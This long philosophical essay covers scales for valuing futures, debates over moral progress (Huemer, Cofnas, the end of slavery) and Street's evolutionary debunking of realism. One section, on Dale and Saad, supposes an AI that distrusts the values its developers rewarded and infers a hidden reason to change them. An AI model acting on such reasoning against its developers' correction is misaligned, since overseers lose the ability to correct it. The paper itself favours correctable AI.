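One way to handle uncertainty about which view is right is to average across them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her confidence equally between three views. The unbounded view gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001. The other two limit how good a future can be, and both give common-sense utopia 0.8, but one of them sets no limit on how bad a future can be. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly-great.

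That average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this gives the wrong answer when our knowledge of the universe changes, because learning that there is more to gain shouldn't make the view that places the most value on gaining it irrelevant. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging in this way would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence on everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it had been.

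They compare the methods using a choice between two plans. The cautious plan gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of eutopia and 5 per cent of extinction. The ambitious plan gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. Suppose eutopia is worth 1 on every view. Dystopia is worth −1 on the unbounded view and the view with a floor, but −10,000 on the view without a floor. The simple average then gives the cautious plan about 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −333.

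Suppose instead that dystopia is worth −10,000 on both the unbounded view and the view without a floor. Eutopia is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and still 1 on the other two. The cautious plan now averages about 167 and the ambitious plan about 1,667. A third method adjusts the views so that the values of each vary by the same amount across possible outcomes, and it puts the cautious plan slightly ahead.

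Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which plan to choose. They think the better methods give unbounded views more influence over choices between good futures, which would make a person who is unsure about ethics fairly fussy overall. But when the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two plans, we learn little from a figure like "0.53 of the best" unless we know which method produced it.

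### Doubts about the scale

The scale may not exist, because it requires that a moral view can rank any two prospects, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "a very substantive assumption". Someone might think that a world of great art and a world of great contentment are both superb, without thinking that either is better or that they are equally good. On her view, a great many futures could have no better available alternative. That would make her view easygoing in a different way, which is not covered by the survey of linear and bounded views.

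Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim that such views are unreasonable, and they note that the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some views with gaps in their rankings still allow measurement. The person who can't rank art against contentment can still say that a world with more of both would be better, and that the digital servants' world would improve if their owners freed them. But she can't say how large the shortfall is, so she has no basis for claiming that improving the future matters 36 times as much as ensuring survival.

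A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* raised another problem with the choice of endpoints by asking what happens above the 99.99th percentile. If most of the possible value lies in the best 0.01% of futures, a "best feasible future" might be far worse than what is possible. A score of 1 would then no longer mean that things had gone about as well as they could.

A more common complaint is that it seems perverse to describe a hundred billion wonderful lives with a number like 0.0000000001. Part of this complaint comes from mistaking a ratio for a description of those lives. The number doesn't imply that the people are miserable or that their friendships are shallow, just as a rich woman doesn't become poor when we compare her with a billionaire. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that common-sense utopia would be wonderful in absolute terms.

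But the number does more than compare sizes. By definition, a future with that score is no better than a one in ten billion chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Anyone who finds that ranking monstrous has a real disagreement with the linear view, and a change of tone won't remove it. (She can accept the ranking and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, because the scale measures how good prospects are and doesn't settle which one anybody may choose.)

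Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that we may be wrong to feel that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future. People often believe that one more achievement would make their lives nearly perfect, then get used to it and want something else. In the same way, we may think common-sense utopia leaves little to improve because it would solve the problems we have now, while its inhabitants might see far better possibilities. This is a reason to distrust our intuition, but it doesn't support any particular low estimate of utopia's value. People in common-sense utopia could also be right to feel that they had most of what matters.

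### Whether a narrow target is worth aiming at

Even if the target is tiny, a modest improvement can be better than staking everything on hitting it. Suppose the future is on course for a value of 0.03. A bold plan offers a 2 per cent chance of a best feasible future (value 1) but would otherwise reduce the value to 0.005, for an average of about 0.025. A modest reform would raise the value to 0.04 for certain. The reform is better, even though it leaves the future far from eutopia. If the bold plan had a 10 per cent chance of success, its average would be about 0.10 and it would be better than the reform. In this example, the target's narrowness matters less than how much each plan changes the odds.

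The political philosopher Gerald Gaus made a related point about ideal theories of justice in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). The nearest improvement may lie in a different direction from the ideal. A society may then have to give up a gain it can see clearly to pursue an ideal it understands poorly, because our picture of the ideal becomes less reliable the further away it is.

MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Viatopia would probably involve very low existential risk, many flourishing moral outlooks and careful decisions. Most of these would also improve an ordinary, imperfect future, so aiming for viatopia may seldom conflict in practice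 with making such a future better.

Fragility also makes it hard to improve the future much by correcting one mistake at a time. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader pointed out that if value depends on many factors, fixing one still leaves the others wrong. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but it leaves almost all of that potential unrealised. The reader thought it better to focus on worlds that would otherwise get things systematically right, through better reasoning, bargaining and wealth, and to protect them from disasters such as a permanent dictatorship.

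The reply was that this depends on the number of factors. With a hundred independent factors, perfecting one raises the average value from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹, which is still negligible. With five, it raises the average from about 0.03 to 0.06. If the other four are already at 0.9, perfecting the fifth brings the future's value to 0.66, and a change that improves all five together could do even more. Anyone choosing what to work on therefore needs to know whether societies tend to correct their moral mistakes together, one by one, or not at all.

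## What the history of moral change shows

Two centuries ago slavery was legal in much of the world, women could vote almost nowhere, and no country was a democracy by modern standards. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, and about half of all countries are democracies. Societies have corrected several things that most people now regard as serious mistakes, at roughly the same time. Whether this is a reason to expect future values to be close to the moral truth depends on what caused the changes.

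### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that people became more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook on which people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. Few societies of the past lived by it. European governments once executed people for stealing cabbages and tortured suspected witches until they named others. Europe's murder rate was about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 and is about 3 today. Huemer's argument runs roughly as follows:

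1. Attitudes to war, slavery, torture, democracy, race and women have all shifted in the same direction, over centuries and in nearly every country. The changes also fit together as parts of one moral outlook.
2. Biological evolution is too slow to explain this. Nobody thinks that American racists began having fewer children in the 1960s and so died out.
3. Saying that culture changed only restates what needs explaining. A separate cause for each reform would make it a coincidence that they all point the same way.
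4. In fields with objective truths, such as astronomy, societies start with very different beliefs and slowly come to agree.
5. So the best explanation is that liberalism is at least approximately true and people have gradually been discovering it.

In Huemer's account, moral progress can happen without anyone seeing the whole truth. In every society, some people are a little less biased than the rest and notice an error, though they can usually move only a short way from the views around them. John Locke, for example, defended religious toleration in the seventeenth century but refused to extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they argue better and because reflective people often have influential jobs. The next generation starts from the improved view and can notice errors the reformers missed.

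This would support optimism, because a mechanism that has corrected errors for centuries might correct ours too. But the argument depends heavily on the lack of a good rival explanation.

### Explanations that leave moral truth out

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) begins by disputing that history was illiberal until recently. Nomadic foragers studied in the twentieth century allowed no man to give orders to another and had strict rules for sharing meat. Their ancestors had probably banded together against domineering males. Hierarchy returned with farming, because large armies with commanders defeated small bands that had none. If so, the modern liberal trend is partly a return to an older arrangement, though foragers were often merciless to outsiders and usually gave women less say than men.

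People at the bottom of a hierarchy have always had selfish reasons to want better treatment. When they gain enough power, they demand it, and their success encourages others. An enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read aloud the state constitution's claim that all men are born free and equal, and she sued for her freedom and won.

Safety then changes people's feelings. Signs of violent injury appear on 13.4 per cent of pre-Columbian hunter-gatherer skeletons, compared with 2.7 per cent of those from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities. Cities were probably safer because governments kept the peace, as almost everyone had wanted all along. Cofnas doubts that people discovered killing was wrong when they moved to cities. People who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it, and people who don't fear their neighbours sympathise with them more easily.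 This helps explain Huemer's coincidence, because power for the majority, safety and sympathy could together move views on many issues in a liberal direction.

Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) adds other causes, including shared technology, lessons from history, and people's efforts to make their moral views consistent. The last cause makes it hard to separate the two camps strictly, since a realist would also expect consistent reasoning to remove errors.

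Cofnas claims only that the trend is poor evidence for realism, not that realism is false. Suppose someone gives realism a 50 per cent chance, and thinks agreement on liberal values was 80 per cent likely if realism is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false. Observing the agreement should raise her confidence to 80 per cent. If Cofnas then persuades her that agreement was 60 per cent likely even if realism is false, her confidence should fall to 57 per cent, only slightly above where she started.

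In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) accepts this criticism of Huemer's kind of realism, on which moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. But he thinks Cofnas's story supports another kind, on which moral truths are truths about what it is rational for people to do, given their aims. Enslaved people are better off free. Their oppressors may also do better in the long run under fairer rules because, as Railton argued, oppressed people tend to rebel. On this view, societies that followed enlightened self-interest were moving towards moral truth without perceiving anything mysterious.

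Different versions of the theory predict different routes to liberalism, so Arvan thinks we can test them against history. The philosopher David Gauthier holds that rational people accept fair rules as a bargain to limit harms that markets cause, such as pollution. On Arvan's own account, people can't foresee their futures, and cheating and violence end in disaster often enough that a prudent person avoids them.

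History could show that liberal values serve people's interests, but Arvan needs separate philosophical arguments to show that what serves people's interests is right. He also admits that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression all their lives, which makes it unclear whether morality, on his theory, applied to them. Even if Arvan is right, optimists get less than they wanted, because enlightened self-interest gives owners little reason to free contented digital servants they don't care about.

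### What would tell the explanations apart

Cofnas points out that the American colonists demanded freedom from Britain but kept their slaves. The French revolutionaries proclaimed equality but banned women's political clubs in 1793. Cofnas asks why these men applied equality only to themselves if they had grasped a moral truth about it. Huemer can reply that, like Locke, they saw only part of the truth, so half-finished reforms do little to settle which view is right.

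Knowing who pushed for each reform and who made sacrifices for it would be more informative. Huemer's account gains support when people with nothing to gain argue for a reform that demands sacrifice, on behalf of victims who are powerless and not especially appealing. Cofnas's gains support when reform follows the victims' political strength, or the sympathy that comes from safety and close contact. Arvan's gains support when oppressors give way because oppression has become too burdensome to maintain.

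Another test is whether moral change survives hard times. People don't stop believing in germs when their country becomes poor and violent. If they quickly lose their concern for outsiders, that concern probably depended more on comfort than on discovery. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose theory Cofnas discusses, expect this loss because they think human moral psychology evolved to become less inclusive when outsiders seem threatening.

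### Four decades of surveys

Surveys cover a short period, but they record what people say they believe, which laws and murder rates don't. The largest source, the World Values Survey founded by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, has interviewed national samples since 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

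According to Inglehart's theory of modernisation, economic security leads people to care less about obedience and more about choosing how to live. Inglehart and a colleague tested this in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, using three waves of surveys from 65 societies with three-quarters of the world's population. Economic development was associated with more tolerance, trust and political participation. But a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past had a lasting effect on a society's values, however rich it became. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel were confident enough in their model to make predictions for the coming decades.

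Christian Welzel's later work concerns "emancipative values", which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. According to *Cultures and Persons*, he found that these values had risen in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 nations, wealth and emancipative values each predicted a rise in the other, though Welzel had to extrapolate some scores because many countries missed the early surveys. *Emancipating Sexuality* found that the rise in emancipative values continued in the 2011 to 2014 survey wave.

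Yet national values have moved further apart. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part in the survey at least twice, with 406,185 respondents in total. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven waves, and differences between countries tended to grow on 27 of them. The spread of national averages increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. The changing list of countries doesn't explain this, because the pattern also appears among 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their values differed more in both later decades than in the 1990s, although the divergence seems to have levelled off after the 2000s.

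A general rise and a growing gap are compatible if some countries change faster than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between about 2000 and 2020, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Gaps also grew because some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent between their first and latest surveys, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

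Divergence could still be a stage on the way to agreement. Suppose every country will move from 0.2 to 0.8 over fifty years, but half of them start fifty years late. The gap will grow from nothing to 0.6 and then close. Four decades of data can't distinguish this from a permanent split. Some evidence suggests that the late countries aren't simply catching up, though. Hong Kong was about as rich as Canada throughout the period, so wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. Neighbouring countries have also grown more alike while regions have moved apart, which suggests that people take their values partly from those around them.

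The surveys weaken Huemer's claim that liberal change reaches virtually every country, at least for recent disputes about sex, family and obedience, but none of this undoes the agreement that slavery is wrong.

### Why slavery ended

The abolition of slavery is the most impressive item on Huemer's list, and he uses it to explain how a moral truth could affect history without physically acting on anything. He argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people were likely to recognise eventually that slavery is seriously unjust. Since people tend to abolish what they recognise as seriously unjust, abolition was likely too. The argument depends mainly on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which abolition alone can't establish.

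MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that the end of slavery was contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. He drew on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), a study of how the British campaign against slavery began. Many people in Britain had thought slavery wrong long before anyone organised against it. Brown argued that the campaign of the 1780s owed much to particular circumstances, including the American War of Independence, which made Britons anxious to prove their nation's virtue. Without that crisis and a small network of committed Quakers and evangelicals, this disapproval might never have led to a campaign.

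Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were in decline and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. If that is right, antislavery campaigners mattered less than they seemed to, and industrial growth would probably have ended slavery without them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The economic historian Robert Fogel similarly found that slavery in the American South was profitable until the Civil War.

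Thomas Haskell proposed in 1985 that markets had their effect through people's consciences rather than their profits. In his account, people learned from long-distance trade to keep promises and think about remote consequences, so they began to feel responsible for suffering far away. The Dutch are a difficult case for both economic explanations. They had one of the most commercial economies in Europe, yet they never had a popular campaign on the British scale and kept slavery in their American colonies until 1863. *The dynamics of moral progress* takes a middle position, arguing that beliefs and institutions changed together, but that social and economic conditions, along with what people were in a position to know, contributed most to the change.

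The evidence against Williams supports Huemer's view a little. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against a trade that did them no harm, and in 1833 the government agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending. Narrow self-interest doesn't explain either well, but sympathy might. Cofnas notes that abolitionists used drawings of conditions on slave ships to good effect, and that Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* expressly to awaken sympathy. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in the revolution that created Haiti.

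Every country has abolished slavery, and Huemer asks whether that can be a coincidence. It needn't be, because the abolitions weren't independent. Forethought observes that many countries acted under pressure from Britain, then the strongest naval power in the world. The abolitions are therefore much weaker evidence of moral convergence than if each country had reached the same conclusion separately.

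Abolition may have been contingent in when it happened or in whether it happened at all. Suppose that, without the British campaign, a similar movement had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Slavery would then have had about a 37 per cent chance of lasting another century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting another five centuries. MacAskill's case is strong for the date but weaker for whether abolition would ever have happened, because nobody can test whether another movement would have arisen. But a delay could become permanent if a regime with the technology to lock in its values took power before abolition.

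### Projecting the trend forward

Anyone who judges the past by present values is likely to find progress, because the past produced those values. Suppose a society's values change at random, with no direction at all. If σ² is the average squared size of one century's change, and each change is independent of the others, the average squared distance between today's values and those of *n* centuries ago is

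*n*σ²

If values drift at random, people nine centuries ago will typically seem about three times as wrong as people one century ago, and history will look like progress towards our own values. Huemer has a partial answer, which is that random drift wouldn't lead separate societies to the same values. But a powerful common influence could. Forethought suggests that modern values might be much more authoritarian if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, and people brought up with those values might also think that history had been progressing towards them.

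Progress also looks less steady when judged by standards other than the prevailing ones. On the total view, the shift to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Many people with quite different views would count mass imprisonment and factory farming as steps backwards.

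Even if the improvement is real, its causes may not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that rulers would have less reason to listen to their citizens if machines did the work and the fighting. Liberal societies may also have prospered because modern economies reward educated people who can think and move freely, and that advantage could disappear. Huemer's mechanism would be less affected than Cofnas's, because good arguments don't depend on the economic value of human labor. But the people who make them might have less power to get them adopted.

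Victims who can't speak for themselves have gained least so far. Concern for animals has spread, which shows that moral concern can extend beyond groups that organise on their own behalf. But factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Sympathy has so far had little effect on the scale of a cheap and popular practice whose victims are out of sight. People a society never creates will be even easier to overlook.

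The historical record gives some support to moderate optimism. Societies can abandon an old and profitable practice within a few generations, and arguments on behalf of strangers can help bring this about. The record also suggests that further improvement is fairly likely where victims have power or their suffering is obvious, as long as those conditions last. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting people to get everything right, especially on questions where nobody complains. Enslaved people could run away, revolt, sue for their freedom and describe what had been done to them. Contented digital servants would do none of this, so the case for freeing them would have to succeed almost entirely by argument.

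## Whether a moral truth would be found and acted on

Digital servants who never complain could be freed only if somebody found a sound argument for freeing them, their owners cared about it, and the people who cared had the power to act. If there is an objective truth about how to treat such minds, optimists expect a civilisation that keeps inquiring to complete all three steps. But even the first step is a problem, because it is hard to see how a moral truth could affect what anyone believes.

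### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known version of this worry. She argues against realists who think that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values, or would value after reflecting.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on human values. People almost everywhere judge that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that kindness should be returned. A creature with the opposite values would have run off cliffs and attacked its own young. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies, like a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it, and that considered moral judgements grew out of these rather than being inherited themselves. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel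 they ought to kill other males' offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits the details are speculative but thinks the outline is secure.

Realists then have to say whether evolution's influence on our values had anything to do with moral truth. If it didn't, our values could match that truth only by luck, as a boat pushed around by wind and tide could reach Bermuda only by luck, so most of them are probably wrong. One could object that people also reflect, and that reflection has changed a great many moral views. Street agrees, but she points out that we can test a moral judgement only against ordinary facts and other moral judgements. If evolution has distorted all our moral judgements, reflection just checks bad ones against other bad ones.

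So realists would do better to say that selection did favour true moral beliefs. Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons much as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis, but she thinks her simpler "adaptive link" account is better. On that account, our ancestors benefited from judging that they should feed their children because the judgement led them to do it, whether or not it was true.

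She also asks how recognising the truth would have helped our ancestors. An animal needs to notice a fire or a predator, but most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the ability would use energy. Many people now reject some human tendencies, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The adaptive link account explains these easily, because favouring one's own group tended to help relatives and people likely to return the favour. The tracking account can't explain them by saying that our ancestors recognised a truth.

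This question is harder for some kinds of realist than for others. Non-naturalists believe in moral facts that Carlsmith, in *The despair of normative realism bot*, describes as irreducibly "over and above" facts about the natural world. On the usual version of this view, these facts don't cause anything.

Naturalists identify moral facts with ordinary facts, which do have effects. But some naturalist theories don't count as realist on Street's definition. On Railton's account, for example, what is good for a person would change if her fully informed desires changed. A naturalist could insist that goodness is the same natural property whatever anyone desires. Street thinks the problem remains, because although we may well have evolved to notice the natural facts, we still need to explain how we came to single out the right ones as good.

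### How realists reply

Some realists defend tracking directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it all fail.

Others think Street's argument proves too much, because if it refutes realism about reasons to act, it also refutes realism about reasons to believe. Judgements about what counts as good evidence are also judgements about reasons, and evolution presumably influenced them too. Yet it seems crazy to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of notes for a philosophy seminar, presents this as a common response. The objection gives us grounds to suspect a mistake in Street's argument but doesn't identify one, and she could accept the wider conclusion.

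The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds a "relaxed" form of realism, in which different domains have their own standards of truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that this view doesn't need a tracking relation and so escapes Street's version of the dilemma, but faces another version.

Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* (2011) gives the most detailed causal explanation of these replies, and it considers two cases. In the first, pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain is usually bad. Evolution made our ancestors enjoy food, sex and their children's welfare, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is good, then making these things pleasant both made them good and led people to value them, without anyone having to detect a moral fact. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase he takes from David Enoch, whose similar reply assumes that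 survival is good.

In the second case, either pleasure is not usually good or pain is not usually bad. Most of our moral beliefs are then probably false, but Skarsaune thinks that they would be false however we had evolved, and that evolution therefore poses no new problem for moral realists.

This won't help anyone who wants independent evidence that pleasure is good, since evolution would probably have led us to think so either way. I think it is still a fair defence of realism, because Skarsaune only set out to show that evolution adds no extra reason for doubt. Optimists about the future need a stronger argument. His assumption is about whether pleasure is good *for the person who feels it*, which doesn't imply that everyone has reason to promote it. He also allows that evolution may have pushed people away from the truth outside a core area that includes things like food, health and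 social standing. Questions about how many people to create and what we owe to artificial minds fall well outside that core. And even if a pre-established harmony makes some of our beliefs true, it gives us no way to find and correct the false ones.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that a general ability to reason can reveal moral truths as it reveals mathematical ones. If so, it should keep working in cases our ancestors never met. Street objects that moral reasoning needs moral premises, so the proposal depends largely on whether reason can supply one by itself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it can, and that the best candidate is impartial concern, since natural selection would hardly have favoured it. Others might suspect that impartial concern is ordinary sympathy extended by a liking for consistency. Sinhababu would add experience as another source of moral knowledge, because someone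 in agony seems to learn something about agony that no evolutionary explanation undermines.

### Minds that come out of training

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers Street's argument as applied to AI systems, whose values have a different history. In the paper's illustration of the general idea, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. An argument of this kind can apply to all of someone's values or only some of them.

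If people train an AI to share human preferences, it may also learn the errors that evolution left in those preferences. Dale and Saad give the example of a bias against digital minds, which humans might have because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors, not because digital minds matter less. An AI that learned from such people could come to endorse owning digital servants, even if it was one itself.

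The AI could also apply the argument to its own values. It may know that its developers rewarded certain moral opinions, and that they would have done so whether or not the opinions were true. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to a person who comes to distrust the values of a strict upbringing. Developers probably couldn't keep such arguments from a capable system, because the premises are scattered across its training data. If the system noticed gaps in that data, it might infer that someone had hidden a good reason for it to change its mind.

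Whether training tracks moral truth better than evolution did depends on who does the training. Natural selection favoured traits that produced more offspring, while human raters reward answers they approve of. Raters can at least sometimes recognise a good moral argument, so moral truth can influence what a model learns in a way it could not influence evolution. But that influence depends on the raters' judgement, and Street questions whether human moral judgement tracks moral truth.

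Dale and Saad recommend building AI systems that change their values too little rather than too much, as long as people can correct them later. A mistaken change in a powerful AI could be catastrophic, while a missed improvement may only cause delay. They suggest, for example, a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. This caution seems sensible, but it creates a problem for the optimists. It would protect a system from bad arguments but also slow its response to a good one, and the people who would have to approve the change might not recognise it as good.

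### Knowing what is right and not doing it

Even if future people found the moral truth, they might not act on it. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. Externalists think someone could sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it.

Forethought argues that people might fail to find a moral truth or act on it whether internalism or externalism is true, although internalism looks better for optimists. For example, suppose an owner has digital servants worth a million pounds to her. She can ask a perfectly reliable adviser whether she must free them, and she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the answer is yes. If internalism is true and the belief would be strong enough to make her act, asking will cost her £400,000 on average. If she cares only about money, she has good reason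 not to ask. She will ask only if doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, matters more to her than the million pounds. If externalism is true, she can safely ask, learn that she must free them, and keep them anyway.

Forethought suggests that something similar happens now with charity. Some people would rather not hear a lecture about their duty to give, while others accept that they have the duty and still don't give. The writer Brian Tomasik said in 2014 that he wouldn't feel obliged to follow the moral truth even if someone published it in a book. He would read the book out of interest and go on doing what he was most moved to do.

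The internalist gap may be smaller than it looks. The owner can easily avoid one adviser, but if everyone else in her society knew the answer, she would have to avoid her neighbours and her children too. Her grandchildren might grow up with the belief before they owned anything. So avoidance works best while a truth is new or disputed, or when people can choose what they hear, which they may well be able to do. Forethought points out that politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it, not whether it is mistaken. People could use AI advisers in the same way.

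Not everyone would defer to a wiser version of themselves, either. You might suspect that after endless moral reflection you would no longer value your partner's happiness above a stranger's. Forethought asks whether that suspicion would stop you from buying your partner a birthday present, and for most people it surely wouldn't. The wiser self could try to explain its reasons, but a Sumerian priest would struggle to follow the case for online privacy, and you might struggle as much with reasons that took a million years to work out.

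Another hope was that very rich people would satisfy their own wants and give away the rest. Billionaires own roughly $16 trillion. A real return of 5 per cent would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or around 6 per cent of that return. Forethought treats this as weak evidence, but it suggests that wants can grow with wealth. Some people might keep wanting more galaxies however many they had.

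### Intelligence and goals

A mind much better than ours might not have these failings, but it still could if the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky relies on, is true. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines the thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

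David Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis. He thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so knowledge alone would not give a mind new goals. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on this view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a mind might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

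Many realists reply that a fully rational mind would see that counting grains of sand forever is pointless, and would stop. Bostrom answers with an example from Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there might be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a superintelligent sand-counter might lack the ability to do so.

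Realists can accept the orthogonality thesis without giving up much, because it is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, notes that his answers to critics appeal to the possibility of final goals that are stable and override everything else. A realist can grant that such minds are possible and still hope that the ones people build will be open to reasons. One participant in an online discussion thought the thesis almost certainly false of some processes that produce minds, such as natural selection, and true of others, such as Q-learning, a standard way of training a system through rewards. If that is right, we can't use general arguments about intelligence to work out what our successors will want, and would need to know how they came to be.

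### Whether those who listened would have power

That discussion followed a post by Jim Buhler, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*. Buhler lists seven conditions for a civilisation to do what is objectively best. There must be a moral truth, and it must be possible to find and recognise it. The civilisation must find something it takes for the truth, accept it however strange it seems, and be right about it. It must then act on that truth successfully and never drift away from it. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 48 per cent.

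One reader objected that these conditions are too strict, because people who fail several of them may still be influenced by moral facts in ways that matter. Buhler agreed, but replied that the more complex or fragile the moral truth is, the further we should expect such people's actions to be from it.

His more distinctive argument concerns competition. He imagines that Denmark wants to do what the moral truth requires, and France just wants to occupy as much of space as possible. The Danes have to divide their effort between expanding quickly and making sure their colonies do what they are supposed to, while the French can put everything into expansion. Suppose their ships are equally fast, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If the Danes spend an extra ten years on checks, and the French have enough ships, the French will reach every galaxy ten years before them. On this argument,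 it hardly matters what the moral truth is unless it happens to favour expansion.

Carlsmith listed this freedom from checks among the advantages that rivals with good values would find hard to copy. The Danes are least handicapped if they can quickly build successors that stay loyal, or if they and the French can agree not to race.

The reader who thought Buhler had set the bar too high also doubted that frontier values would take over everywhere. The fastest expanders win at the edge of settled space, but most people would eventually live far behind it, where there is nothing left to claim. In a sphere a billion light years in radius, the outermost million light years make up only about 0.3 per cent of the volume. The interior might select for long-term survival and efficient use of materials instead. And if the first colonists' values hardly changed, the frontier would have few new variants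 to select from. Most of the civilisation would then be only about as keen on expansion as its keenest founders. These effects would weaken or change the pressure against moral truth in most places, without favouring moral truth.

Wei Dai suggested that selection might favour civilisations that find moral truths and act on them. Perhaps a civilisation can't become really powerful unless it can do philosophy and is generally motivated by the results. Philosophy gave the West logic and science, which helped it to dominate the world. If the same ability also reveals moral truths, the most powerful civilisations will tend to be the ones that find them.

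Buhler said that Dai's suggestion made him update his view, but he thought it assumed that there is a moral truth and that people can find it. It would also require the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. Someone else pointed out that Western expansion involved several genocides, so the philosophy that brought power plainly didn't bring morality at the time. That seems to me the right objection. Logic and science led to better ships and guns regardless of what their owners believed about the people they conquered. Dai's suggestion requires moral insight to develop along with logic and science, but in this case it came late, if at all.

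### If there is no moral truth

All this assumes that there is a moral truth to find. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that even some people with quite antirealist views expect convergence to lead to a near-best future. They need a different explanation for the convergence, since they can't say that everyone will discover the same moral facts.

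On the simplest kind of subjectivism, "good" means whatever I now prefer, so the world converges on the good only by coming to share my present preferences. Other people want other things, and each person cares especially that she herself doesn't starve, so the world can't converge on everyone's preferences at once. Convergence is more plausible if "good" refers to idealised values, the ones people would hold after reflection, because people who disagree now might agree then, but they would need to agree on a great deal.

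Two hedonists who have both become classical utilitarians still have to settle what exactly counts as happiness, what size and type of brain (or other physical structure) produces it most efficiently, and which of the vast range of possible experiences is best. Forethought calls open questions like these "free parameters". For an antirealist, nothing in the experiences themselves determines which is best.

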